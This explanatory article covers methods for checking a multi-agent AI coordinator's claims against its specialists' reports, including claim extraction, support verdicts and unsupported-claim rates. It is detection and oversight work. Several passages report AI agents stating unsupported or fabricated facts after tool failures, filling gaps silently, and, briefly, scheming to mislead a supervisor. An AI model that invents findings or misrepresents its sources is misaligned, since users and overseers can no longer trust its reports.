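# Checking an AI coordinator's claims against its specialists' reports

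## What is an unsupported claim in a coordinator's recommendation?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one task. Each agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, with tools such as web search or database access. In a common design, one agent, called the coordinator, splits the user's request into subtasks and hands them to other agents, called specialists. Each specialist returns a report on its subtask. The coordinator reads the reports and writes one answer for the user, called the recommendation.

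A coordinator's recommendation can contain statements that no specialist made. To find them, a check splits the recommendation into single claims and looks for support for each one in the specialists' reports and any other material the coordinator was allowed to use. It flags every claim that this material contradicts or does not support.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working example. A user's query goes to a lead agent, which plans an approach and starts several subagents, each with its own search task. The subagents search the web at the same time and send back what they found. The lead agent combines the findings and starts more subagents if it needs more information. A separate agent then adds citations before the text goes to the user.

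Names for the coordinator and specialists vary from system to system. Anthropic calls the coordinator a "lead agent" or "orchestrator" and a specialist a "subagent" or "worker". Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, call the coordinator a "supervisor agent", while Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the specialists "delegates". "Aggregator" can mean the coordinator, but it can also mean a different agent. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), the aggregator merges what several reader agents extracted into a short report on each task, while a separate orchestrator draws up the plan and sets the tasks.

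In the layout that Reid and colleagues describe, each specialist exchanges messages with the coordinator rather than with other specialists, and generally does not see the whole task. Rauba and colleagues point out that the coordinator receives a specialist's output but usually not the documents or reasoning behind it. A sentence that the coordinator adds while writing may therefore reach the user without being seen by a specialist who could correct it.

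### Claims, support and the four verdicts

In an invented case, a retailer asks whether to change its packaging supplier from firm A to firm B. One specialist reports that A charges €1.20 a box and B €1.05. Another reports that B delivered late on 4 of its last 50 orders. The contracts specialist reports that the agreement with A runs until March, and that it could not open the annex on exit fees. The coordinator recommends switching on the grounds that B charges €1.05 a box, 12.5 per cent less than A, that B has never missed a delivery date, and that the agreement with A carries no exit fee.

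A claim is one statement that a reader can understand and check without the surrounding text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a very similar unit, the standalone proposition, as a declarative sentence that makes sense once the reader knows what time it refers to. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and neither does "George Harrison was 25 years old", because it doesn't specify when he was that age. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out" qualifies.

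A passage supports a claim if a reader who accepts the passage must also accept the claim, a relation called entailment. Rashkin and colleagues suggest testing for this by putting "according to" and the source in front of the claim, then asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. "According to the price report, B charges €1.05 a box" passes this test, but "According to the contract report, the agreement carries no exit fee" fails it.

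In practice, "must" can be applied more or less strictly. Rashkin and colleagues let whoever runs the test decide how confident the hearer has to be. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the passage to raise the warrant for the claim above a threshold fixed in advance, because otherwise other people cannot reproduce the judgments. It also treats support only as a relation between two texts. A passage on the right topic may not support a claim, and citing a passage does not make it support the claim.

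Each claim receives one of four verdicts. A claim is supported if it appears in a report, in the same or different words. B's price is an example.

A claim is derived if it follows from the reports by a step that someone can show. No report contains the figure 12.5 per cent, but anyone can work it out from the two prices. The claim about George Harrison is also derived, given a source with his date of birth (February 1943) and the month of the album (November 1968). Some steps need more than arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes and ask whether a source with those numbers supports a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that the trilogy consists of these three films and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. A separate verdict for derived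 claims lets a reader see the added step and reject it.

A claim is contradicted if it conflicts with a report. For example, a report of four late deliveries in the last 50 orders contradicts a claim of a perfect delivery record. Wang and colleagues add that the two statements must be about the same period. If the report had covered last year and the claim only this year, both could be true.

A claim is unsupported if none of these verdicts applies. The sentence about the exit fee is unsupported because the specialist could not open the annex and nothing else in the reports is relevant to the fee.

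The boundaries between these categories are a little unclear. Wang and colleagues count "Q3 revenue exceeded $2B" as supported by a figure of $2.1 billion, but a stricter judge might call it derived. This distinction matters much less than the one between derived and unsupported, because neither supported nor derived claims are flagged.

### Reported, in the source, or true

Three questions about a claim are easily confused: whether a specialist reported it, whether the specialist's source contains it, and whether it is true. The packaging case shows how the answers can differ.

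| Claim in the recommendation | Did a specialist report it? | Is it in the specialist's source? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B charges €1.05 a box; the specialist misread €1.50 on B's current price list | Yes | No | No |
| B charges €1.05 a box; the specialist copied the figure correctly from an outdated price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| B's boxes are safe for food; B's website shows this correctly, but the specialist left it out of the report | No | Yes | Yes |
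| B opened in 1987; the date is right and came from the coordinator's training | No | No | Yes |

The claims about price are supported yet false, and the claims about food safety and the founding date are true yet unsupported.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also describes such cases in real "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In one run, a search tool's summary of several pages about a new United States Space Force office included a commitment to share tracking data, although none of the pages mentioned one. A specialist repeated the commitment, and the coordinator passed it on accurately, with links to real articles. The coordinator's sentence was therefore supported by its inputs but not by the sources. In another case, parts of the coordinator's sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food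 safety appeared nowhere in its inputs, although the article it cited discussed some of those points.

Keeping the questions separate makes it possible to tell which agent made an error. Hirsch and colleagues test each agent only against its own inputs, which they assume for the test are faithful to the sources. Blaming the coordinator for the Space Force sentence would have led a developer to spend time repairing the wrong agent. It is also much easier to compare a sentence with a handful of reports than with what may be hundreds of source documents.

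A claim can therefore be judged "supported" and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave source quality to other measures. Anthropic likewise grades source quality separately from whether claims match their sources.

### What the coordinator may draw on

Suppose the retailer had mentioned in its request that it buys 200,000 boxes a year, and the coordinator wrote that switching would save €30,000 a year. No specialist reported the savings or the number of boxes, but the claim is still sound because it follows from the price report and the retailer's request. Someone who checked it only against the specialists' reports would wrongly flag it as unsupported.

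So whoever runs the check has to list the permitted inputs first. The list always includes the specialists' reports, and usually the user's request and any documents that came with it. If the coordinator has its own tools, as many do, the list also includes their results. The main agent in *AOrchestra* (2026), for example, can either act directly or delegate a subtask.

The right list of inputs differs even between systems that do the same job, so Hirsch and colleagues had to draw up a separate one for each system they studied. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the coordinator works from research notes, plans from a planning agent and a registry of web pages that the system has verified. The registry matters because a sentence may be based only on a page's title. In TrajectoryKit, another system they studied, the coordinator never searches the web itself, but it can ask for a summary of a page whose address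 it already has. Those summaries count as inputs alongside the specialists' responses.

The list of inputs has to be fixed before the verdicts because, as Wang and colleagues use the term, a passage supports a claim whether or not any agent retrieved it. Without a fixed list, somebody could defend almost any true statement by finding a web page that contains it, and the check would become a test of whether each claim is true. The coordinator's own drafts need particular care because, if they count as inputs, an early draft will support any claim that the coordinator made up in it.

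### How unsupported claims arise

Most of the known ways unsupported claims arise require no intention to mislead. The simplest is that a language model includes background knowledge from its training in the answer. *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared coordinated agents with a single agent on business tasks. On a compliance task, the coordinated answers sometimes added outside sanctions lists and claims about penalties, while the single agent kept closer to the narrow checklist. The scoring scheme marked the additions as incorrect, which shows that they went beyond the task but not that each one was false.

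Unsupported claims can also arise when a specialist fails, or returns half of what it should, and the coordinator writes as if the material were complete. The most detailed evidence comes from single agents whose tools fail, so it applies to coordinators only by analogy. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave models tools that returned nothing usable. A typical fabrication in their scheme is a precise bank balance where the tool had returned garbled characters. The models invented values mainly when the tool's response still carried a status of "ok". When the response was marked as an error, they nearly always reported the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a table and gave their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue across all rows. The correct figure was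 $48,750. A coordinator is in much the same position when a specialist's report arrives incomplete and without a warning.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines a setup closer to a coordinator with specialists, though its agents worked for separate people or organisations and held private documents. Lead agents often submitted their final text before the agents they had contacted replied. Some wrote that a document was "not provided" when it was held by another agent they had never asked.

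The instructions can make this worse. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found none that specified what the model should do when a tool fails. AI-Q's coordinator is instructed to fall back on a best-effort analysis when searches return too little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "silent gap-filling" as one way communication between agents fails. A coordinator can instead report the gap, as in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), where an orchestrator that runs into a limit returns the supported findings and a list of what is still missing.

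Conflicting reports can also lead a coordinator to make unsupported claims, because the user wants one answer. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, describes an aggregation step that reconciles opposing answers statistically and passes on a coherent result. If one specialist reports a delivery time of four weeks and another eight, "about six weeks" is coherent, but neither specialist reported it. If the coordinator picks four weeks, the claim agrees with one report and contradicts the other, and the user never learns of the disagreement. MS-Agent, another of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, handles conflicts better, at least in its design, because it can store each one as a separate record with a description, a resolution and the evidence for that resolution.

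The last route, in which a coordinator writes down an inference as a finding, is the hardest to judge. Suppose a report shows that complaints about broken goods fell in the month after a change of boxes, and the recommendation credits the new boxes with the fall. That may well be right, but the report gives only the order of events, and nobody could show that the cause follows from it. Wang and colleagues use "derive" for any content produced by transforming a source, including a faulty summary, so in their vocabulary such a claim can be derived without support. The verdict "derived" also requires that the step from source to claim hold.

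A coordinator with an aim of its own could write the same sentences. Rauba and colleagues discuss scheming, in which agents covertly pursue goals other than the ones they were given. They are mostly concerned with specialists that mislead a supervisor, but a coordinator is also a language-model agent, and it decides the final wording. In 2025, Reid and colleagues judged that most of the risk to organisations came from limited ability rather than deception, but they advised organisations to watch for change.

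The text of an unsupported claim rarely shows why the coordinator made it. When it wrote "The agreement with A carries no exit fee", the coordinator could have been filling a gap or pushing towards B. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly note that an outside observer cannot tell a false "not provided" from deliberate deception without the logs of what each agent did. The check would flag the exit fee claim in either case, because it only compares the claim with the permitted inputs. Whoever follows up the flag can then look in the logs for what the coordinator did after the contract specialist reported that it could not open the annex.

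## How is a recommendation broken into claims that can be checked?

A whole sentence is often too large a unit to check. In "Firm B charges €1.05 a box and has never missed a delivery date", the price matches the reports but the delivery record doesn't. A checker who gives the sentence a single verdict must either accept the false claim or cast doubt on the true one. Claim extraction, the first step of the check, splits the sentence into separate statements so that each can get its own verdict.

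Hirsch and colleagues checked whole sentences because deep research systems tend to attach citations to sentences. They counted a sentence as a hallucination if the inputs supported only part of it. This works well enough for counting an agent's errors, but the reader of a flagged sentence still has to work out which part is wrong.

The usual way of splitting more finely goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). In that study, three commercial systems wrote biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the split. Other annotators looked up each fact in Wikipedia, and a biography's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 facts a sentence, and 40 per cent of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported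 ones. It scored 58.3 per cent overall, while PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5 per cent. Those models are long obsolete, but most later methods still follow the same steps.

Biographies suit that method unusually well. Min and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never conflicts with itself. A coordinator's recommendation can violate all three assumptions, because people can dispute whether the reports support a judgement, an exit fee matters more than a founding date, and specialists can disagree with each other.

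### The steps of extraction

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences, but each sentence then loses its context. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives the extractor the user's question and the two sentences on either side. This may not be enough for a bulleted list. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which describes Microsoft Research's extraction method Claimify, gives the example "Investing in renewable energy sources". This could be advice or a report of what a company has done, and the line that makes the meaning clear may be ten bullets earlier. Recommendations often contain lists, so it makes sense to give the extractor the introductory line with every item.

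Next, the extractor sets aside text that asserts nothing checkable, such as "This is an important decision". Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in only 63 per cent of the sentences they labelled from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Many sentences mix checkable and uncheckable content, so Claimify rewrites them to keep only the checkable part, for example by cutting "happily" from "Happily, B charges €1.05 a box". *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that a cruder relevance filter, in the earlier method SAFE, threw out checkable claims. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) prompts its extraction model to include a claim when in doubt, favouring recall over precision. That is the right preference here too, because a pointless claim wastes a few seconds, but the check can never flag a claim that the extractor dropped.

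The extractor then splits compound sentences. "B charges €1.05 a box and its boxes arrive within four weeks" becomes two claims. Language models usually do this, but grammar software can catch compound sentences they miss. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) look for certain subordinate clauses and for conjunctions between two clauses that each have their own subject and verb. Their rules don't flag "Paris and Berlin". In a sample of 200 claims, the grammar test had a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a search for words like "and" and "because". Splitting claims where the test found a join cut the rate of compound claims by 47 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the data.

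The extractor replaces pronouns and vague references with names, because after the split a claim such as "its boxes arrive within four weeks" no longer shows whose boxes they are. The original FActScore extraction skipped this step and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game."

Deciding how much context a claim needs is harder. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the claim is written as "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes regulating something else, and the claim would be judged false. They propose also writing the fullest possible version of each claim and checking both. If the two verdicts differ, the missing context matters. On a test based on this idea, with Google as the source of evidence, 81 per cent of Claimify's claims passed,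 against 78 per cent for each of three rivals. A coordinator's recommendation can have the same problem, since "Delivery takes four weeks" could match a report on either supplier.

Some sentences remain ambiguous even in context. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", AI may have advanced both fields at each company or only one at each. Claimify discards such sentences. That is reasonable in general fact-checking, but when checking a coordinator it would be better to mark the sentence as unclear and pass it to a person, because the user will still read it.

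The extractor has to keep negations, dates, units and hedges. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) contrasts "may acquire" with "will acquire" to illustrate how dropping a qualifier changes the meaning. Tran and colleagues partly automate this step with software that lists the dates, numbers, sums of money and names in the original sentence and requires each to appear in at least one claim. The software would still pass two claims that swapped the two suppliers' prices, since both prices would be present. It also doesn't look for "not" or "may", so those words need a separate test.

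Finally, the extractor removes duplicates. Tran and colleagues convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and treat two claims as duplicates if their lists have a similarity of at least 0.92. Claims that differ only by a "not" or a digit can score very high on such measures, so it is worth comparing those details before deleting anything. The extractor should also record where each claim came from. The output format in *To Call or Not to Call* has a field for the original passage, which lets a reader go from a flagged claim to the sentence it came from.

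### How finely to split

There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into smaller claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim for each state, and then into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They decided not to score methods on how small the resulting claims are.

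Magomere and colleagues compared extraction methods, including ones that produce very many or very few claims, by how well a separate model could then judge the texts. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported texts. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.92 claims per text and scored 65.5 per cent. DyDecomp, from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), adjusts the split to suit the model that does the checking. It averaged 1.66 claims and scored 65.9 per cent. Magomere and colleagues' own method averaged 8.14 claims and scored 71.8 per cent.

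The average obscures how poorly DyDecomp's coarse claims work for finding unsupported statements, which is the purpose of the check. On long answers from Copilot, the checking model using these claims recognised 94 per cent of the supported answers but only 8 per cent of the unsupported ones, which is too few to be useful. With the finer claims of Magomere and colleagues, it recognised 61 and 50 per cent respectively.

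Other researchers doubt that splitting helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised models, at two to four times the cost, and advised against splitting until someone showed a clear benefit. Results on claims about numbers conflict. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported a gain of 31.6 per cent, while *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found a loss, mainly because some sub-questions concerned side issues and the model's reasoning followed them.

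In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a claim into smaller ones reliably helped in their tests only when the model received both the evidence specific to each smaller claim and the correct verdict on it. They split rumours from Twitter into smaller claims and had people pick out the evidence for each one. With that evidence and the correct verdicts, the model's macro-F1 on the whole rumours rose from 0.564 to 0.627. When every smaller claim came with the same pile of evidence instead, the gain was too small to be reliable. With matched evidence but without the correct verdicts, the score fell to 0.549, below the result without splitting. On another dataset, where the model had a shared pile of evidence and no verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

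These experiments all test whether splitting helps a model judge the whole text. A check on a coordinator is meant instead to show someone which statement has no support, so it would need to split the recommendation even if that didn't improve overall accuracy. But the results of Akhter and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of splitting depends on finding the right passage for each claim.

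A middle course is to split the text only as far as clauses. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries and arranges the result as a claim tree, with the summary at the top, its claims below, and the evidence for each claim below that. Before checking the claims, it sorts them into "extractive" ones, which should appear directly in the source, and "inferential" ones, which need a step of reasoning. The model writes out that reasoning as numbered premises and conclusions. In the packaging case, B's price would be extractive and the 12.5 per cent saving inferential.

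Averaged over five datasets, HalluTree reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and unsupported texts) of 74.6 per cent. The best specialised model reached 76.1 but gave no reasons for its verdicts. When Oomen and colleagues treated every claim as extractive, HalluTree's accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent, and when they treated every claim as inferential, it fell to 72.6. Sorting the claims into these two types therefore improves accuracy, and it also gives the later steps an early indication of which claims might be judged "derived".

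### Claims peculiar to a coordinator

Researchers developed most of these methods on biographies, encyclopaedia articles and chatbot answers. A coordinator also writes about the reports themselves and how they fit together. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the writing stage in research agents links results to the hypothesis and states what the evidence supports, as well as summarising. Those links are new material, and a method designed for biographies can easily lose them.

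"All three specialists agree that B is the better supplier" is a factual claim about the reports. It breaks down into three smaller claims: that there were three specialists, that each gave a view on which supplier is better, and that each chose B. Checking it requires reading every report, since no single passage could establish it. In the packaging case the claim is false because none of the specialists compared the suppliers overall. Checking "No specialist found a problem with B" also requires reading every report, and a specialist who never looked for problems doesn't count as having found none.

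When the coordinator attributes a fact to a specialist, the extractor must keep the attribution. For example, "The price specialist confirmed that B charges €1.05" should produce one claim about the price and another about what the specialist reported, because both matter. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) advises dropping the attribution from medical answers, where a prefix like "They said" gets in the way of checking the medical fact.

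A comparison across reports can be checked if the reports cover both sides. Checking "B is more reliable than A" requires a delivery record for each firm, but the packaging reports give only B's. The extractor should keep the comparison as one claim, because splitting it into "B is reliable" and "A is less reliable" would make it harder to see that A's record is missing. It should also add a separate claim for any figure the coordinator quotes. *QuanTemp* found that comparisons are among the hardest numerical claims to verify.

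A coordinator can also blend two reports into a false combination. *From Tokens to Semantics* gives the example of a bank that expanded its equities desk in London and opened a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summary might read "expanded its equities and fixed-income operations in London and Frankfurt". Splitting the summary into claims helps if the extractor writes out every pairing of business and city, because "the bank expanded its equities operation in Frankfurt" then becomes a separate claim with no support.

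Causal links are the easiest claims to lose when a recommendation is split up. "Complaints fell because the retailer changed its boxes" contains three claims: complaints fell, the retailer changed its boxes, and the change caused the fall. An extractor that splits the sentence at "because" keeps the first two, which the reports may well support, but loses the causal claim, which the coordinator added.

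Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this weakness on a large scale. They shuffled the events in summaries of books and television episodes and had a model write a smooth new text in the shuffled order. Each event was still true, but the text now implied false causes. They measured how well various methods could tell these texts from the accurate summaries, on a scale where guessing scores 50. FActScore reached 50.5. The best result, 64.2, came from a model that read each text whole. Checking the order of events as well as the events themselves improved on the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8 per cent. Magomere and colleagues address the problem earlier, by having the extractor label the relations in a sentence, such as cause, comparison, attribution and negation, before splitting it.

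Only some statements of confidence can be checked. "B delivers on time about nine times in ten" is a factual claim that follows from four late orders in 50. "We are 90 per cent confident that B is the right choice" can't be checked, because the figure isn't in any report and can't be calculated from them. The extractor should still keep it as a claim, since a reader may take it for a finding. The extractor should also keep words of confidence inside other claims. If the contracts specialist wrote that there "may" be an exit fee, the word "clearly" in "there is clearly an exit fee" is the only sign that the claim goes beyond the report.

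Advice such as "Switch to B" is neither true nor false, so no report can entail it, and Oomen and colleagues filter advice out before checking. Doing the same with a coordinator's answer would leave its most important sentence out of the check. The extractor can instead replace the advice with the reasons stated for it. "Switch to B, which is cheaper, since leaving A costs nothing" gives two claims, that B is cheaper than A and that leaving A costs nothing. If each reason stays linked to the advice, a reader can see which advice is affected when a reason turns out to have no support.

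Advice often contains factual claims. For example, "Give A notice before the agreement ends in March" includes the claim that the agreement ends in March. "The contracts specialist recommends switching" is a factual claim about a report, though it looks like advice. If the coordinator gives no reasons, the extractor should record that, so that readers don't mistake an empty list of claims for a check that found no errors.

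### How extraction goes wrong

An extractor can introduce errors of its own. The invented sentences below each show one kind.

| Sentence in the recommendation | Faulty extraction | Better extraction |
|---|---|---|
| B delivers free of charge if the retailer orders 10,000 boxes at a time. | B delivers free of charge. | B delivers free of charge if the retailer orders 10,000 boxes at a time. |
| B charges €1.05 a box. | B charges a price. | B charges €1.05 a box. |
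| B has replaced the glue that failed last winter. | B has replaced its glue. | B has replaced its glue. B's glue failed last winter. |
| B's late deliveries fell after it opened a second depot. | The second depot reduced B's late deliveries. | B's late deliveries fell after it opened a second depot. |

Medical answers contain many "if" clauses, so claims extracted from them often lose conditions, as in the free delivery example. Huang and colleagues examined the claims extracted from three such answers by hand. Of the 75 claims from FActScore's prompt, 17 had lost a condition or qualifier and only 14 had no faults. Their own prompt, which describes the common faults and includes eight worked examples, produced 39 claims, of which four were incomplete and 28 were sound. Three answers is a tiny sample, but it is easy to give the extractor examples from the kind of text it will handle. Rules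 that split sentences by grammar need an exception for "if" clauses. The rules of Tran and colleagues treat adverbial clauses, including "if" clauses, as separate claims, which would cut off the condition.

Claims can also become too small to be informative. Almost any report on B would support "B charges a price". In *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, Lo, Shalin and colleagues show a sentence about a film that yields the claim "This movie exists". They use a graph that links every mention of the same person or thing across the claims to restore missing details, in this case the names of the film's stars. Splitting a recommendation no further than its clauses avoids much of this problem.

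The sentence about the glue presupposes that the old glue failed, and an extractor that looks only for direct assertions will miss this. Metropolitansky and Larson offer a partial remedy. They have a model list every piece of information in a sentence and then check whether the extracted claims cover it. By this measure, Claimify captured 87.6 per cent of the checkable information, and VeriScore, the method that *VERISCORE* introduced, captured 56.1 per cent. An implied claim can still be missing from both lists, so it may help to ask the extractor directly what must already be true for the sentence to make sense. Limits on the number of claims can also cause omissions. The procedure in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows at most ten claims per answer, which a long recommendation would soon exceed.

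Asking for implied claims makes the extractor more likely to make the opposite error, adding meaning that isn't in the text. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), language models rewrote statements from citizen consultations so that each could stand alone. In 100 rewrites that human annotators had to correct, 72 per cent of the errors (not of all rewrites) were analysis or conclusions that the model had added, even though the prompt told it to add nothing. Extraction from plainer text is much more accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader couldn't understand alone. Metropolitansky and Larson judged that the original text entailed 99 per cent of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore, but only 89 per cent of those from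 DnD, another method.

An extractor that improves the text can also hide an error. If the coordinator wrote that B charges €105 a box, the extractor might change it to €1.05, and the check would then find support for a claim the coordinator never made. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* guards against this by instructing the extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they are implausible or contradictory.

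An extractor can't copy the coordinator's words exactly if it also has to replace pronouns with the names they refer to. Claimify puts whatever it inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so a reader can tell the coordinator's words from the extractor's. Each claim should also be tested against the sentence it came from before it is compared with any report. If the sentence doesn't entail the claim, the extractor made the error and has to try again. Tran and colleagues allow a model only one attempt at repairing its own list of claims, because it can create new compound claims while fixing the old ones.

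## How is each claim matched to the specialists' reports?

Extraction produces a list of claims. Matching takes them one at a time, finds the passages in the reports that bear on each, and tests whether those passages entail it. In outline:

```
P = every passage in the permitted inputs, stored with its author

for each claim c:
    K = the passages in P that may bear on c
    if a passage in K conflicts with c:
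        verdict = contradicted
    else if a passage in K states c, in the same or other words:
        verdict = supported
    else if passages in K together entail c by a step someone can show:
        verdict = derived
    else:
        verdict = unsupported
    record c, the verdict, the passages, their authors and any step
    flag c if the verdict is contradicted or unsupported
```

P has to hold the reports exactly as the specialists returned them, not as the coordinator summarised them.

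The search for K is only meant to save work. With three one-page reports, for example, the check can skip the search and compare every claim with the complete reports. In longer reports, the search may miss the passage that supports a claim, so the check should compare the claim with the complete reports before flagging it as unsupported.

The test for conflict comes first because reports can disagree. If one report gives a delivery time of four weeks and another gives eight, as in the earlier example, a check that looked for support first would accept "delivery takes four weeks" and never find the conflict. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use the same order to classify how a claim changes as five agents rewrite it in turn. Their entailment model sometimes gave a different contradiction score when they swapped the two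 texts. Accepting a contradiction in either direction produced more false contradictions, so they used only one direction.

The dataset in *TRACER* (2026), a study of agents that use tools on text and images, offers a usable format for recording each match. Each sentence of an answer has an entry that gives the tool call it is based on, the exact passage, and the relation between them, labeled as quotation, compression or inference. Here, a quotation or a faithful compression would count as supported, and a sound inference as derived.

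The rule behind the pseudocode is short. Write S ⊨ c when the passages in S together entail c. Then:

> Flag c if there is no set S ⊆ P such that S ⊨ c.

The rule uses sets of passages because a claim may depend on two reports together. If the reports disagree, the rule must also flag c when any passage in P contradicts c. The passages in S must also be consistent with one another, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement.

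Under this rule, it is much easier to show that a claim is supported than that it is unsupported. A reader can confirm a "supported" verdict in seconds by reading the recorded passage, but an "unsupported" verdict has no passage to check, so its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

The unsupported rate of a recommendation is then:

> unsupported rate = flagged claims ÷ all claims

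Cao and Dou use nearly the same formula. They count a piece of information as unsupported only if neither the original claim nor any available evidence entails it with a probability of at least 0.50. They then divide the number of unsupported pieces by the total number of pieces, or by one if there are none. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also gives a text with no factual content a perfect score of 0. For a recommendation without any claims, "no claims found" is a better result than a rate of zero.

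### A software purchase

In another invented case, a company asks whether to buy some software, and the coordinator consults three specialists. Finance reports a three-year cost of $1.2 million. Legal reports that the vendor's liability is capped at 12 months' fees and that the contract lacks a data-processing addendum, which would govern how the vendor handles personal data. Security reports two medium-severity flaws and adds that the vendor supplied no results from a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into the system).

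The coordinator recommends buying the software, which it says costs $1.2 million over three years, an average of $400,000 a year, and is within budget. It also says that liability is capped at one year's fees, the software passed its penetration test, and all three specialists find the risk acceptable.

| Claim | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The software costs $1.2 million over three years. | Finance: three-year cost of $1.2 million | Supported |
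| It costs $400,000 a year on average. | Finance: the same passage; $1,200,000 ÷ 3 = $400,000 | Derived |
| The cost is within budget. | No passage gives a budget | Unsupported |
| Liability is capped at one year's fees. | Legal: cap of 12 months' fees | Supported |
| The software passed its penetration test. | Security: no result supplied | Unsupported |
| All three specialists find the risk acceptable. | No report gives a view on this | Unsupported |

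Three of the six claims get a flag, so the unsupported rate is 3/6, or 50 per cent. "Buy" isn't in the table because it is advice.

The second claim needs the words "on average" because Finance gave only a total. Without them, the coordinator would be claiming that the company pays $400,000 every year. Whether the budget claim counts as derived depends on the list of permitted inputs. It would be derived if the company had mentioned a budget of $1.5 million in its request.

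The rate also depends on how the extractor splits the last claim. If it split it into one claim for each specialist, five of the eight claims would be unsupported, or 62.5 per cent, for the same recommendation.

Two statements contradict each other only if they can't both be true, so Security's report doesn't contradict the claim about the penetration test. The vendor may have passed a test without sending the result, failed one, or never run one, and Security's sentence is consistent with all three. Security's report would contradict the claims "The vendor supplied its penetration-test result" and "Security found no flaws".

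People also find it difficult to tell contradicted claims from unverifiable ones. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest to label claims from an AI research assistant as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable. When a claim contained information that the source lacked, the contest's annotators sometimes chose "contradicted" and sometimes "unverifiable", even when they gave almost identical reasons. In a check on a coordinator, both labels lead to a flag, so confusing them doesn't change the unsupported rate. But labelling an unverifiable claim "contradicted" misleads whoever follows up the flag, who should ask the vendor for the missing result rather than assume that a test went badly.

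The specialist's wording of a gap also affects the verdict. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear descriptions of the same tool results. Agents made far fewer unsupported claims when the description made clear what the tool had covered and how complete its result was. Models checking the agents' false answers also reversed their verdicts once they saw the clear wording. "Penetration test: no findings" would be a poor way for Security to report that nothing arrived, because a coordinator or a matcher could easily read it as a pass.

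### Why similarity is not support

The way to match a claim that takes the least computation is to compare its numbers, names and identifiers exactly with stored data. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools keeps a signed record of each call, including the number of results and key facts such as senders and prices. The system then compares the agent's answer with these records. Basu tested it on 1,800 invented exchanges, two thirds of which contained a planted error. The system caught 91 per cent of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4 per cent of the clean answers. Each check took about 12 milliseconds and needed no extra call to a language model.

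These results depend on the tools returning structured data and partly on the agent labelling its own claims as direct or inferred. For an inference, the system verifies only that the premises exist, not that the conclusion follows from them. Basu acknowledges that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

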